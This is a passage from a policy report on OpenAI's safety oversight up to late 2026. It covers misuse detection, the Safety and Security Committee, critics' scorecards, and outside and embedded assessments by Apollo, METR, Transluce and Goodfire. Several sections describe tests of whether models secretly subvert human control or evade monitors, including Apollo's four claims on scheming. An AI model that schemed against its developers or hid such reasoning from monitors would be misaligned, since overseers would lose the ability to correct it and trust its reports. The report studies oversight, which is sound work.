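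The senators had asked how large a problem must be before OpenAI's monitoring after release would detect it. OpenAI has since published a good deal about misuse, including a report on AI-enabled "false front" operations and a community safety report, both in October 2026. But nobody can answer the senators' question from reports of misuse that a company has caught, because 1,000 closed accounts could be nine-tenths of the abusers or one in a hundred. An outsider could measure OpenAI's detection rate by planting harmless imitations of misuse at different scales and counting how many it finds. OpenAI could give the result to a regulator in confidence.

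### Impact assessments and the White House commitments

A retrospective impact assessment would compare the effects OpenAI expected a model to have with what happened after people used it. OpenAI is not known to have published one for any major model since the July reply. The company writes system cards and their updates around a launch, so they are mostly forecasts. The reports on the Hugging Face attack are retrospective, but they cover an accident inside the company.

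In 2023, OpenAI and other developers promised the White House, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test models before release, to protect unreleased models from theft, to report publicly on what models can do, and to develop ways of marking AI-made sound and images. The senators asked for documents showing how OpenAI would meet these commitments. The GPT-4o system card is such a document for testing and public reporting on that model, though it came late.

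The commitment on marking content covered sound and images but not text, so OpenAI did not break it by holding back a tool for detecting ChatGPT's writing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that the company had held the tool back for about a year, partly because many loyal users disliked the idea.

OpenAI made further promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. They include independent assessments of its safety controls, which the 2023 text did not specify.

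### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the safety committee on 28 May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes. When Kwon cited the committee to the senators, Altman, the chief executive, was a member and so was helping to oversee his own decisions.

The review led to changes, which OpenAI announced on 16 September 2024. Altman had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. The other members were Nakasone and two more directors, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and it could, with the full board, delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. OpenAI published the committee's recommendations but not the evidence behind them.

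The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, agreed not to oppose the plan in return for conditions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said these would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

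Under the conditions, the committee remains part of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release. On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The Foundation must give the committee proper staff and resources, and it had a year to add a director who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI could have withdrawn the 2024 arrangement on its own, but it would now have to answer to two state attorneys general for doing so.

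The committee is not known to have halted a release. This is weak evidence that it is ineffective, because managers may hold back a model they expect the committee to reject. An annual count of the releases it had reviewed, delayed or approved with conditions would give outsiders something to check without exposing secrets.

The Hugging Face attack also happened during internal testing, before any release, so a power to halt releases could not have prevented it. A well-staffed committee might still have looked at the test environment.

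### The critics' scorecard

In November 2026 a group campaigning for stricter oversight of OpenAI published *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard on the first year of the conditions. The group judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, "but not the intent". It had already told Bonta in May that the board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight".

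The critics' best evidence is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed on 9 September 2026 to meet the condition. The critics call this a last-minute appointment, though by their own account it came about six weeks before the deadline.

The critics also question whether the committee has enough staff. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, had raised doubts in November 2025 about relying on a handful of part-time directors. The critics add that board members have personal stakes in OpenAI's suppliers. They cite a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which they say Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold equity. D'Angelo was one of the committee's first members, so the claim is relevant to the committee's independence,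 though it doesn't show that the stake affected any safety decision.

The critics write that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement and dissolved four safety teams, ending with the preparedness team just before the Hugging Face attack. In one passage they date all four closures to the period since the restructuring, but OpenAI dissolved the first team on their list, Superalignment, in May 2024. The pattern of closures is real, but it began before the year they were grading.

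Neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general are known to have replied to the scorecard. Bonta's office has not publicly said whether the company has met the conditions, and it holds most of the evidence that could show this, such as details of the committee's budget and staffing.

### Outside testing before the embedded assessors

The experts who tried to make GPT-4o misbehave in 2024 worked within a programme that OpenAI ran. By 2025 the company was also using specialist organisations. In a Future of Life Institute survey, it listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as well as the government institutes, and said that testers had received both early versions of o3 and the final launch candidates. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), OpenAI argued that such assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots.

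OpenAI could give outside testers generous access while setting tight terms for publication. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw written reasoning, which ordinary customers don't see. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the post. Readers can't know what METR might have added, though they can trust that it believed what it published. In July, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* listed a separate assessment, which found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with.

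### Altman's pledge and the agreements of November 2026

On 12 September 2026 Altman made a much broader pledge, that OpenAI would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, as Anthropic had just announced it would do. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before the assessors published them.

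The first agreements followed on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Paid by OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Yes |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Unknown | Yes |
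| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second assessment, of its monitors, is under negotiation | Unknown | No |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No |

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported that METR and Transluce may accept computing credits. Goodfire's work is the least like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

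Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting human control.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are hard to establish, particularly the third, which depends on complete records of what the models did. Apollo will see training data, intermediate versions of models and behaviour that monitors have flagged, but only for models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

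Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is better than the arrangement METR had in June, because readers will at least learn where a gap is. The Safety and Security Committee will also see the full reports and can question the assessors directly, which gives it a source of information that doesn't come through management.

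### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics accept that the four organisations are credible but deny that the agreements fulfil Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in an NPR story that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Staff can tell an assessor what to look for, she argued, and Apollo can talk only to people whom OpenAI has approved in advance.

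Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired weeks earlier, called the September promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that during his last week there he had seen outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI for slightly better access, although Altman had already promised far more. Both men had a grievance against the company, but they had also seen how it dealt with outside assessors.

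Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The article compared the agreements with METR's October proposal, in which METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

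OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as "deep". The company presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. The newsletter writer Zvi found that plausible, but noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

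In the ordinary sense of its words, the pledge had not been kept by the end of November 2026. An employee doesn't have to negotiate which months of the company's records to see, and can usually talk to any colleague. OpenAI could still keep the pledge, since Altman is not known to have set a deadline and the company calls this a first phase. There are good reasons to limit outsiders' access to models that can carry out cyberattacks, though OpenAI lets its own researchers work with them.

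Zvi's more basic objection, which also applies to the 2024 promises, was that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest is Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, which will look at how test results inform decisions to release a model. Staff had raised that question about GPT-4o.
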